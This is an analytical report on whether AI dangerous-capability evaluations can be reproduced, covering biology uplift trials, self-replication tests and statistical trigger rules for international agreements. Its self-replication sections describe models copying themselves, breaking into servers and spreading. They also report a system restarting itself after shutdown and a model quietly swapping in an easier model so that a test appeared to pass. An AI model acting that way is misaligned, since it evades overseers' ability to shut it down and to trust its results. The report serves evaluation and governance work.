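GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* points out that a long randomised controlled trial (RCT) doesn't fit between two model releases. It recommends running trials separately from releases, about every six months, and names a shortage of skilled staff, more than money, as the main obstacle. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. The Network has so far left such studies out of its guidance, so its members have no agreed method to repeat.

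### What outsiders can check

Publishing a biology test in full could teach people how to do harm, and it would let developers train on the answers. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public benchmarks online. Developers therefore keep many tests private, and Anthropic also shares some of its thresholds and results only with its outside testers.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, examined what eight developers had disclosed by June 2025. It found ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and no published information on such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. For tests other than the public benchmarks, readers could seldom tell what a test measured or how another developer's model would do on it.

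Ho and Berg don't think security explains all of this secrecy. In its trial, for example, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the range of the scale, although doing so seems unlikely to help an attacker.

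A reporting standard called STREAM tries to separate necessary secrecy from the rest. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks developers to state, among other things:

- the threat that a test relates to, and which results would rule the capability in or out;
- the exact model version, the safeguards in force and the elicitation methods;
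- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score;
- who the human comparison group were and how well they did;
- how often human graders agreed with one another.

Question format can change an evaluation's verdict. For its o3 report, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a public multiple-choice benchmark, into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Gringras's findings on question format suggest that a second laboratory running the public version could get a quite different result under the same name. Grader agreement matters just as much. Anthropic had outside experts grade Opus 4's answers to 33 questions about biological weapons, then judged the scores unreliable because of the human grading. It did not report how often the graders agreed.

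STREAM improves how tests are reported, but not the tests themselves. Its first version covers benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders replicate a result, because the model, scaffold or questions may be private. They suggest that a third party, such as a government institute, inspect sensitive details and publish a statement, though rival governments would first have to agree on an inspector.

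There is also less independent evidence than the number of published results suggests. SecureBio wrote the VCT, helped to build Anthropic's long virology tasks and co-ran the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Its expertise is a good reason to use its tests, but a fault in one of them could affect several developers' results at once, and comparing those results would not reveal the fault because they would agree.

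### Benchmarks as a stand-in

One reply to these difficulties is to use benchmarks instead of trials. A laboratory can run the VCT on a new model quickly, repeat it as often as it likes and compare the score with those of older models. If two laboratories use the same prompt, scaffold and marking, they should get similar results. Ho and Berg note that benchmarks are the only biological evaluations that allow easy numerical comparison over time and between developers.

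But a benchmark can replace a trial only if we know how much uplift a given score corresponds to. The evidence so far is discouraging. Novices with mid-2025 models outscored experts on the VCT, but people with models from the same period did not significantly outperform the control group in the laboratory. Expert judgement is no substitute either. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* before the Active Site results came out. Respondents expected 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and were wrong about the gap between them.

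A low benchmark score would still be reassuring, but nearly all recent scores are high. Anthropic's threshold for the VCT was the experts' average of 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed it before Opus 4 was released, so Anthropic considered the test saturated. The VCT can still rank models, since Mythos Preview's score of 57.4% is well below the maximum. But every leading model now exceeds the threshold, so it no longer separates safer models from more dangerous ones.

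Raising the threshold would again separate some models from others, but nobody knows where to set it. Regular trials could help by measuring how much uplift people get from models with different VCT scores, and GovAI wants more trials for this purpose. The one large laboratory trial so far provides only a single, very uncertain data point on how uplift varies with VCT score.

### When a trigger rests on "cannot rule out"

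Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by reversing the burden of proof. Its policy when it released Opus 4 in May 2025 required stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological and similar weapons and use them.

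The test results for Opus 4 were mixed. Its uplift of 2.53 was under the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. It beat experts on only 17 of the 33 weapons questions, short of the 27 that would have caused concern. It scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where a score below 50% would have been reassuring and one above 80% alarming. Experts who probed the model saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and applied the safeguards as a precaution. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified, but they did not consider the tests strong evidence that the model could help an amateur build a weapon.

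An ordinary trigger applies once testers show that a model is above the threshold, whereas a "cannot rule out" rule applies until they show that it is below. An inconclusive result therefore triggers the obligation. This works like Karnofsky's buffer, but with no stated width. Anthropic called a result below its own threshold "sufficiently close", with no formula for deciding how close was too close.

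In an agreement between rivals, the rule has the advantage of removing the incentive to test weakly. A weak test rules nothing out, so a state has to test thoroughly to escape the obligation. This works only if someone other than the tested state decides whether the testing was good enough.

The disadvantage is that almost nothing can lift the obligation. Suppose models made no difference and 6.6% of people completed Active Site's tasks with or without one. To have an 80% chance of ruling out even a doubling of that rate at 95% confidence, a trial would need about 460 people per group, or six times as many in total as Active Site had.

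Precaution also restricts legitimate users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still bars dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how biomedical researchers can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos version. A company can make such adjustments within weeks, whereas states would have to negotiate each one.

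Anthropic now treats its leading models as able to help with known weapons, so the debate is now about novel ones. In April 2026, it judged that Mythos Preview was below its threshold for novel weapons, but acknowledged that this model and many others already gave "significant help" on a very literal reading of its policy. It said it would probably revise the wording. In June, it also placed its newest model, Mythos 5, below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes. The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model below the threshold too, partly because it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model.

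Anthropic may have been right each time, and clearer wording is an improvement. But the same company wrote the threshold, chose the tests, decided what counted as disqualifying and revised the threshold as its models improved. If two states adopted "cannot rule out" without settling who makes those decisions, either could say that it could not rule out danger in the other's newest model. The other would have no test that could disprove this before the next model came out.

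## Self-replication evaluations

Self-replication tests should be easier to reproduce than biology trials, because they need no human volunteers and a tester can check for success by sending the copy a message and seeing whether it answers. But in late 2024 and early 2025, researchers in Shanghai reported that ordinary open-weight models had already copied themselves, while Western testers, who were using the same name for a different ability, reported that more capable models fell short.

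### The stages of replication

Test designers usually divide self-replication into four stages: obtaining computing power, obtaining a model's parameters, setting up a working copy and keeping the copy running. The difficulty of each stage depends partly on the model. For example, obtaining the parameters is trivial for an open-weight model, but a closed model would have to get them out of a company that guards them.

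RepliBench, which AISI released in 2025, has 20 groups of tasks covering the four stages. Examples in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones. AISI scores them separately, so no model has to get through all four stages in a row.

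On 11 of the 20 task groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies of themselves and keep access to the machines. A score of 60% therefore does not mean a 60% chance of replicating, and AISI warns that even a model with a perfect score might not be able to replicate. AISI does not appear to have published RepliBench scores for any model released since summer 2025, so the evidence on 2026 models comes from other organizations' tests.

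### The Fudan experiments

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, 2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Each ran in a scaffold that started it in the folder containing its own code and parameters. The researchers told each model to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device, then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. In some failed trials, Llama started a dummy program in place of the model, and a careless marker could have mistaken it for a copy.

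The team first used two computers on a local network and reported that a working copy ended up on the second. It then moved the repeated trials to one isolated machine for security, so the published success rates come from this safer but less realistic set-up.

The team's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models. This time the copy had to run in a separate container, a walled-off environment that behaves like another computer but shares the same physical server. The instructions gave the system the login details, and it had to log in, transfer its files, install missing software and start both the model and the scaffold. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, although the paper gives the number as nine elsewhere. Two succeeded in 70% of trials. A model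 with about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

Ten trials are too few for a rule that treats any single success as a positive result. A system that succeeds in 10% of trials on average has about a 35% chance of failing all ten. Two laboratories with identical set-ups would therefore reach opposite verdicts about 45% of the time. With 50 trials each, they would disagree about 1% of the time.

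### Why other testers reached the opposite conclusion

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea of autonomous replication in 2023. As Pan and colleagues recount, an agent would have to earn money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a plan failed. METR tested agents on 12 tasks. Three involved copying, such as setting up an older open-weight model on a rented server. The agents got stuck in loops and misdiagnosed errors. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's tests of o1 also found that the models fell short.

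METR later drafted a protocol for use in commitments that avoided the need to define replication. It sorted general computer tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level about four times as long as the one below. The evaluator adds up the average success rates at all levels to get L, then converts the total into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4ᴸ / 60

An agent that always succeeds on tasks in the three lowest levels, which take up to about an hour, and always fails on longer ones has an L of 3 and an H of 1.07 hours. METR considered a score below one hour a very conservative sign that the risk was low. Leading models now have much longer horizons on similar measures, so that threshold would no longer distinguish between them. METR also warned that developers might rewrite the tests under pressure once a model had crossed a threshold.

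The Fudan results and the Western ones can both be correct. The Fudan systems started with their own parameters, a computer to copy themselves to and, in the second study, a login, so they had to complete only the third of the four stages. RepliBench also tests whether a model can get computing power and parameters from outsiders who have reasons to refuse, and whether it can keep a copy running afterwards. A model that is good at installing software it already has can still fail these other tests, for example because it can't pass an identity check.

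The tests also differed in what the model had to install. OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked their models to install a different model, Mistral 7B. Pan and colleagues asked models to copy themselves, which they rightly consider more serious because the copy can make further copies. But their task may have been easier, since the folder they supplied included the scripts for starting the model.

Outside obstacles do not fully explain the difference in results, however. o1 failed one of OpenAI's main tasks, getting Mistral 7B running in a container, which is close to part of the Fudan test. OpenAI had rejected several apparent passes because the model being tested had quietly replaced Mistral 7B with a model that was easier to run. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' scaffolds failed to bring out the models' full ability, and point out that the companies did not publish enough detail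 for anyone to check. The Fudan scaffold prompted the model to plan three steps ahead at every turn. Because the models, tasks and scaffolds all differed, the published results cannot show how much each contributed. Running the Fudan models on OpenAI's task would have helped to separate their effects.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of this research, rates the 2025 Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and the RepliBench paper as weak evidence that they can't. It notes that neither shows a model overcoming a realistic series of obstacles to replicate without help. That seems fair. The Fudan studies are good evidence that models could set up working copies of themselves by 2024, but not that those models could have spread outside a laboratory.

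### Results from 2026

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research, an AI safety group, also required the model to break into another server before setting up a working copy there. The closed models could not access their own parameters, so they copied those of an open-weight Qwen model. The last column below gives the success rate recalculated with refusals counted as failures.

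| Model | Parameters copied | Success rate, refusals excluded | Success rate, refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Another model's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Another model's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Another model's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Another model's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Another model's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

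Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Whether a trigger applies to a model can also depend on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B tie if refusals are excluded, but if refusals count as failures, a trigger set at 25% would apply only to the Qwen model. Excluding refusals makes more sense for a test of ability, because a different prompt or further training can often remove them.

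Some copies made copies of their own. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from the first machine to three others in different countries without human help before the researchers stopped the experiment. But the test was easy, because each server had a single, simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the model which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the internet is probably the main barrier to replication outside a laboratory.

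Anthropic published its own results in October in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish in simplified tests. Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, according to *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026.

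Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model, by contrast, completed its whole test in a third of runs. The two findings are compatible because the laboratories set different tasks. The scaffold can also change the result a great deal. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports replication on 88% of the machines its agent had broken into, after the researchers supplied specialised copying tools.

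These studies support the Fudan team's general finding that open-weight models can set up working copies of themselves, but none repeated the team's protocol, so they are not scientific replications. No independent group appears to have published one, although the models are free to download and the team describes its scaffold in detail. Palisade has published its code and records, so a second laboratory could repeat its test too. Until a laboratory repeats one of these tests, nobody can say how much self-replication scores vary between laboratories.

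### Two definitions and their trigger dates

Before states could compare scores, they would have to agree on what counts as self-replication. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Pan and colleagues, has described replication attempts as "relatively easy to define and check for algorithmically, at least for simple attempts". Existing definitions suggest that it is harder to agree on what counts as the ability to replicate. Scientists calling for international red lines in 2024 wanted no AI system to be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", which the Fudan systems arguably could do. OpenAI's highest risk level at the time included a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild", which the Fudan experiments did not test.

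A treaty could use either of these definitions, both invented here for illustration:

- **Weak:** An AI system can self-replicate if, once told to, it creates a separate, running copy of itself with the same functions, without further human help, on any device the testers let it use.
- **Strong:** An AI system can self-replicate if, once told to and without further human help, it obtains computing power that nobody has given it, obtains its own parameters from wherever its developer keeps them or has published them, sets up a working copy, and keeps that copy running for 30 days while a team of defenders tries to find it and shut it down.

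| Published result | Weak definition | Strong definition |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tests, 2023 to early 2025 | Not met | Not met |
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Met by both models | Not met: computer and parameters supplied |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Met by 11 of 32 systems | Not met: computer and parameters supplied |
| AISI's RepliBench results, 2025 | Not tested as a whole | Not met: stages tested separately |
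| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Met by three Qwen models | Not met: no defenders |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Probably met | Not met: simplified tests |

A treaty that used the weak definition of self-replication would have been triggered in December 2024, but two years later no published result meets the strong definition. The two definitions could lead to these different outcomes even if every laboratory had measured perfectly.

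Small changes in wording would also move the date. If the copy had to run on a different computer, the ten-trial results of December 2024 would no longer count. The parties could then argue over whether the team's first experiment with two computers was enough, since the paper gives no success rate for it. They could also dispute whether a container on the same server counts as a different computer. If it doesn't, the first clear case with detailed records might be Palisade's run across several countries in May 2026.

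If a system must copy its own parameters, Qwen3.5-122B would meet the weak definition in Palisade's tests with a 19% success rate, but Opus 4.6 would not, despite an 81% success rate, because it copied another model. A treaty could let closed models copy a stand-in of similar size. Testers would then need to assess separately whether the model could obtain its own parameters, which depends on the developer's security as well as the model's ability.

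Other researchers have added definitions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete, working replica on other machines or clusters, made without human supervision. *SOCK* (2025) combines five tasks into a single "R-score". AISI describes self-replication as models creating copies "without being explicitly prompted to do so". Under that wording, none of the tests in the table would count, because the researchers told the models what to do. An agreement about what models can do would have to allow such instructions. An agreement about what they tend to do would need different tests.

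The weak definition would be a poor basis for demanding obligations. Models that met it were already available for download worldwide by December 2024, and no government could have recalled them. It would also cover some ordinary computer administration, since companies may want an agent to start extra copies of itself when demand rises. But the strong definition would leave the parties little time to respond once a model met it.

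AI companies have not settled on a replacement. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from its policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI also no longer holds up releases because of it.

### Separate stages, full tests and shutdown

One objection to tests like RepliBench is that success at separate stages may not add up to replication. Palisade tracked eight steps, from finding the target to getting an answer from the copy. Opus 4.5 completed 84% of the steps on average but produced a working copy in only 16% of runs, because it usually failed at the last step. Under a trigger based on the average, the model would have counted as highly capable.

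Multiplying the stages' success rates would be better than averaging them. A model that succeeded at each of four independent stages 60% of the time would complete all four about 13% of the time. The actual rate may be higher if the model can retry failed stages, or lower if problems left by one stage make later ones harder. Full tests can also understate ability. Air and colleagues attribute many late failures to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of room for text, both of which a better set-up might fix.

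A full test of the strong definition would be hard to run safely. Testers would have to let a model acquire computing power and resist being shut down, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that isolation can fail. They could use a closed network with simulated banks, cloud providers and defenders, but each simulated part would make the test less realistic. As a compromise, they could test longer and longer sequences of stages inside such a network, with a harmless stand-in for a closed model's parameters.

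Others may object that copying matters less than what happens afterwards. METR, in a passage that Pan and colleagues quote, argues that a misaligned AI system poses limited danger as long as people can easily catch it and shut it down. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which tested more than 20 agents, calls the replication success rate a poor proxy for risk and measures how often and how severely agents replicate out of control. Zhou and Freeman worry about small models that could spread across cheap household devices, because no one could switch them all off from a central point.

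Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. This suggests that a system could copy itself many times before being detected, but their experiment had no defenders who might have noticed sooner. The Fudan team tested shutdown in a single trial, in which a system set up a background program that restarted it after the researchers stopped it. Restarting after one command is far easier than surviving weeks of active searching. A trigger based on persistence would be closer to the danger than one based on copying, but persistence is the stage with the least evidence.

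## From a score to a decision: error, margins and false alarms

Suppose two governments agree on what counts as self-replication or a completed cyberattack, and an obligation applies to any model that succeeds at more than half of 100 tasks. A laboratory then reports that its model succeeded at 53% of them. Whether the governments can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold depends on how far that figure could be from the model's true success rate, and in which direction.

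### The four parts of a score

ISO's formula, y = m + B + e, starts from m, the average over all laboratories. For AI models that average is probably too low, because most mistakes in elicitation lower scores. An extra term allows for this:

y = A − M + B + e

- A is the model's true ability under the protocol, meaning its average score on these tasks if elicitation were as good as the protocol allows.
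- M is what the laboratories' elicitation misses on average. At best it is zero.
- B is the laboratory effect. It is positive if a laboratory writes better prompts than the others, and negative if, say, its software misreads correct answers.
- e is run-to-run noise.

More runs reduce only e. Comparing laboratories shows how widely B varies, but it cannot show M, which lowers the average of all their scores.

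The noise is the easiest part to estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard sampling theory to language-model tests. For N tasks with K runs each, Miller's formulas give

run noise = √(v / (N × K))

where v is the variance of a single result on a task, averaged over the tasks. A task that the model solves half the time has a variance of 0.25, and one that it always or never solves has a variance of 0. If v is 0.1, then 100 tasks with five runs each have a run noise of √(0.1/500), or 1.4 percentage points. If the tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, v is 1/6 and the noise is 1.8 points.

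Measurements on real agents are close to this. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at a set of 500 software-repair tasks. One run of the set has as many attempts as 100 tasks run five times, and single-run scores had standard deviations of more than 1.5 points, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can change its average score.

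The choice of tasks is another source of error, although it does not make laboratories disagree if they all use the same tasks. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's statistical guidance on AI tests, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

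This matters when the parties replace a saturated test, or when each government uses its own secret tasks. If difficulty is spread evenly, the choice of 100 tasks adds an error of about 2.9 points that more runs cannot remove. The same model's scores on two such sets, both fair samples of the same kind of task, would differ by more than 8 points about one time in twenty. The error is larger if the tasks come in related groups, such as several attacks on the same program. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage.

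### A worked example

The pilot that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran in 2024, in which three governments tested the same open-weight model, allows a rough estimate of how widely B varies. On SQuAD 2.0, where the laboratories wrote their own prompts, they scored 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. The average is 77.8, and the scores lie 4.5 below it, 0.3 below it and 4.9 above it. The standard deviation is therefore

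√((4.5² + 0.3² + 4.9²) / 2) = 4.7 points

On GSM8K, the same calculation gives a spread of 3.4 points for the first results and 0.9 points after the laboratories had debugged their code together. The table is for a hypothetical test of 100 fixed tasks with five runs each and a run noise of 1.4 points. It uses the SQuAD spread for laboratories that have not harmonised their methods and the final GSM8K spread for laboratories that have.

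| Step | Not harmonised (points) | Harmonised (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between laboratories | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Run noise | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation of one laboratory's score: square both, add, take the root | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Standard deviation of the difference between two laboratories: multiply by √2 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Difference that two honest laboratories exceed one time in twenty: multiply by 1.96 | 13.6 | 4.6 |
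| One-sided 95% guard band: multiply one laboratory's standard deviation by 1.645 | 8.1 | 2.7 |

Without harmonisation, scores from two honest laboratories could differ by about 14 points. If the threshold is 50%, the obligation would have to start at a score of about 58% to limit false alarms to 5% for a model exactly at the threshold. With harmonisation, the scores could differ by about 5 points, and the obligation could start at about 53%.

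Extra runs narrow the guard band much less than harmonisation does. Fifty runs per task instead of five would cost ten times as much and cut the wider guard band from 8.1 points to 7.8. Extra runs become worthwhile once the laboratories have harmonised, because they would then cut the band from 2.7 points to 1.6.

These figures are rough, because three laboratories are too few to show precisely how much laboratories in general differ. If laboratory effects follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the larger spread runs from about 2.5 to 30 points, and for the smaller one from about 0.5 to 5.5. The intervals overlap, so the pilot does not establish how much harmonisation helps. With only three laboratories, correcting for the small sample raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.92, which would widen the unharmonised guard band to 13 or 14 points.

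The tests were also easy. When scores on GSM8K are about 96%, there is little room for results to differ. Some of the improvement in the table comes from comparing two different tests. On long hacking tasks, laboratories could differ in their tools, internet access and token limits as well as their prompts, so their scores may well vary more.

Large laboratory effects also occur outside AI. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki, 2026) analysed an exercise in which five laboratories gave nanomaterials to rats and measured an enzyme in their lungs. The laboratories used the same doses and rats of the same strain and age, but on a logarithmic scale the variance between laboratories was 11 times the variance within them.

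### Better estimates of the laboratory effect

Having more laboratories test the same model would be the most direct improvement. If all ten members of the Network did so under one protocol, the 95% interval for the spread would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, compared with 0.5 to 6.3 times for three laboratories.

Analysts could then fit a hierarchical statistical model, which treats the laboratories as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software built at AISI to fit such models to expensive tests whose results fall into nested groups. Hong and colleagues used a hierarchical model in their biology trial to combine results across tasks while allowing for differences in participants' skill. The same method could separate the effects of the task, the AI model, the scaffold and the laboratory.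 The Network's third exercise left out the laboratory effect.

A hierarchical model pulls each laboratory's result towards the average, by an amount that depends on how much of the spread is noise. It keeps this share of the laboratory's distance from the average:

s² / (s² + r²)

where s is the standard deviation between laboratories and r is the run noise. With the unharmonised figures, the share is 92%, because most of the difference between laboratories is real. With the harmonised figures, it is 29%, because most of the difference is chance. The adjustment is sensible for estimating a laboratory's usual score. It does not correct for M, since the average itself may be too low.

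Takeshita and colleagues' method distinguishes a laboratory whose readings are too high at every dose from one whose readings rise too steeply as the dose increases. A similar analysis, with token budget in place of dose, could show whether laboratories disagree by the same amount at every budget or disagree more as budgets grow. Their model assumes a straight line, so it would need adapting for success rates that level off near 0% or 100%.

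Using a reference model could remove much of the laboratory effect without anyone having to measure it. Each laboratory would test the new model alongside an agreed open-weight model, and the trigger would depend on the difference between the two models' scores. If a laboratory's habits lower both scores by 6 points, the difference stays the same. Only the noise of the two tests would then remain, so the guard band would be about 3.3 points even without harmonisation.

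Comparing models on the same tasks also helps because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions. If analysts treated two models' results as unrelated, a gap between them would have to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers could detect a gap of 2 to 4 points.

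Liu and Han found that a scaffold can suit one model and not another. Comparison with a reference model would not cancel the resulting error, so the parties would probably need several reference models from different developers.

### Which side of the threshold to put the margin

Inspectors face the same problem when they measure a product against a legal limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from an intergovernmental organisation for legal metrology that specialists know as JCGM 106, describes three kinds of decision rule. For a threshold of 50% and a band of 8 points, they would work as follows:

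| Rule in the guide | When the obligation applies | Error it makes rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance, or "shared risk" | Above 50% | Neither |
| Guarded rejection | Above 58% | False alarms |
| Guarded acceptance | Above 42% | Missed dangers |

With no margin, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% when a result is very close to the limit. Guarded rejection suits cases where an authority needs clear evidence before it acts. In the guide's example, police radar has an uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue tickets only at about 107 km/h or above.

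Guarded acceptance reverses the burden of proof, as Anthropic's "cannot rule out" rule does. It also means rejecting some good items. In another of the guide's examples, 10% of the resistors a factory makes are faulty. Inspection with a small guard band cuts the faulty share of those it sells to about 1%, but the factory also throws away 7 good resistors out of every 100 it makes.

The guide leaves the choice of limits to policy, because that choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be. It also allows for measuring again. For scores between 42% and 58%, the parties could order a second test, but it would have to be in another laboratory, because repeating the test in the same one would leave B unchanged.

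The guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows about. AI evaluators can't do this for M, because they know that elicitation misses some of a model's ability but seldom know how much. An upward guard band makes the problem worse. Suppose that a model's true ability is 60%, well above the threshold, and the obligation starts at 58%. An unharmonised laboratory would score the model below 58% about a third of the time with perfect elicitation, and nearly three times in four if elicitation missed 5 points. If laboratories were harmonised and the obligation started at 53%, the model would score below the starting point about one time in nine with the same 5 points missing.

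The parties could estimate M by having specialists spend months on an older model and recording how far their scores exceed those of the ordinary laboratories under the same protocol. They could then lower the trigger point by that amount. The estimate might not hold for newer models, but leaving M out amounts to assuming it is zero.

### One laboratory's score, the average, the majority or the highest

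When several laboratories test a model, an agreement also has to specify which result counts. If the trigger had been set at 80 for the pilot's SQuAD scores, the highest score, 82.7, would have set off the obligation. The average, 77.8, would not have, and neither would a majority vote, since two of the three scores were below 80. A fourth laboratory that scored 73.3 with equally basic prompts would have lowered the average to 76.7, even though the model was the same.

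The next table compares the rules using the harmonised figures, with the threshold at 50% and the trigger at 52.7%. For the false alarms, the model's true ability is exactly 50% and all the laboratories elicit it fully. For the detections, its true ability is 57%, but only one of three laboratories elicits it fully and the other two miss 10 points.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the stronger model |
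|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, chosen at random | 5% | 33% |
| Average of three | 0.2% | Under 1% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | Under 1% |
| Highest of three | 14% | Over 99% |

Averaging works well against random error, but laboratories that elicit the model badly pull down the result of one that does it well. Averaging makes false alarms so rare that the parties could narrow its guard band to 1.6 points and still have a false-alarm rate of 5%. Even then, the chance of detecting the stronger model would be only about 10%. A majority vote has the same weakness, because two laboratories with poor elicitation can outvote one with good elicitation.

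Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes a high result by chance more likely. With ten laboratories, the false-alarm rate would rise to 40%. The parties can hold the rate at 5% by widening the guard band as laboratories join, to about 3.5 points for three laboratories and 4.3 for ten. Even with the 3.5-point band, three laboratories would detect the stronger model about 98% of the time.

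The highest score is therefore the best basis for a trigger, if it is credible. Someone would have to check the transcripts for cheating, leaked answers and prompts tuned on the test's own tasks. A second laboratory could then rerun the test with the first laboratory's scaffold and prompts. If the two results differed by more than about 5 points, the limit for harmonised laboratories in the worked example, the laboratories would need to find out why before the score counted. In OIML's guide, a suspicious screening result for a banned growth hormone in livestock similarly leads to a confirmation test.

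### Who gains from an error

A buyer and a seller may accept a shared risk because they expect mistakes to even out over many deliveries, but rival states would face few decisions, each with high stakes. If a false alarm stops work on one state's model, its rival gains time. If a test misses a dangerous model, the state that built it keeps its lead, while the danger may fall on everyone. Each state therefore has reason to want a high trigger point for its own models and a low one for its rival's.

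A simple formula shows how far apart their preferences could be. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, D the cost of a missed danger and p the probability that the model is really above the threshold. Acting risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting risks p × D. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + D)

Suppose the state that built the model considers a false alarm 19 times as bad as a missed danger. It would act only if the probability of danger were at least 95%, so with unharmonised laboratories it would want the trigger set at a score of 58%. Its rival considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it would act on a probability of 10% and want the trigger at about 44%. With harmonised laboratories, the two states would want triggers at about 53% and 48%. Better measurement would cut the gap between their positions from 14 points to 5 without changing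 their interests. The United States and the Soviet Union had a comparable dispute over estimates of the size of underground nuclear tests.

The decision rule also affects how a state could manipulate the outcome. If scores are averaged, a state could enter a laboratory that tests the state's own models weakly. If laboratories vote by majority, it could recruit friendly ones. If the highest score decides, a rival could enter many laboratories and wait for a lucky result, or use a scaffold that contains some of the answers. A fixed number of laboratories and a compulsory rerun would limit abuse of the highest-score rule. Protecting an average from weak testing is harder, because poor elicitation leaves little evidence.

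Applying the same rule to both sides would help, since a state that demands a generous margin for itself must grant one to its rival. But if both governments dislike the obligation, they may both prefer a test that rarely triggers it, and the people who would be harmed by a missed danger take no part in the negotiation.

### When a few points are a few weeks

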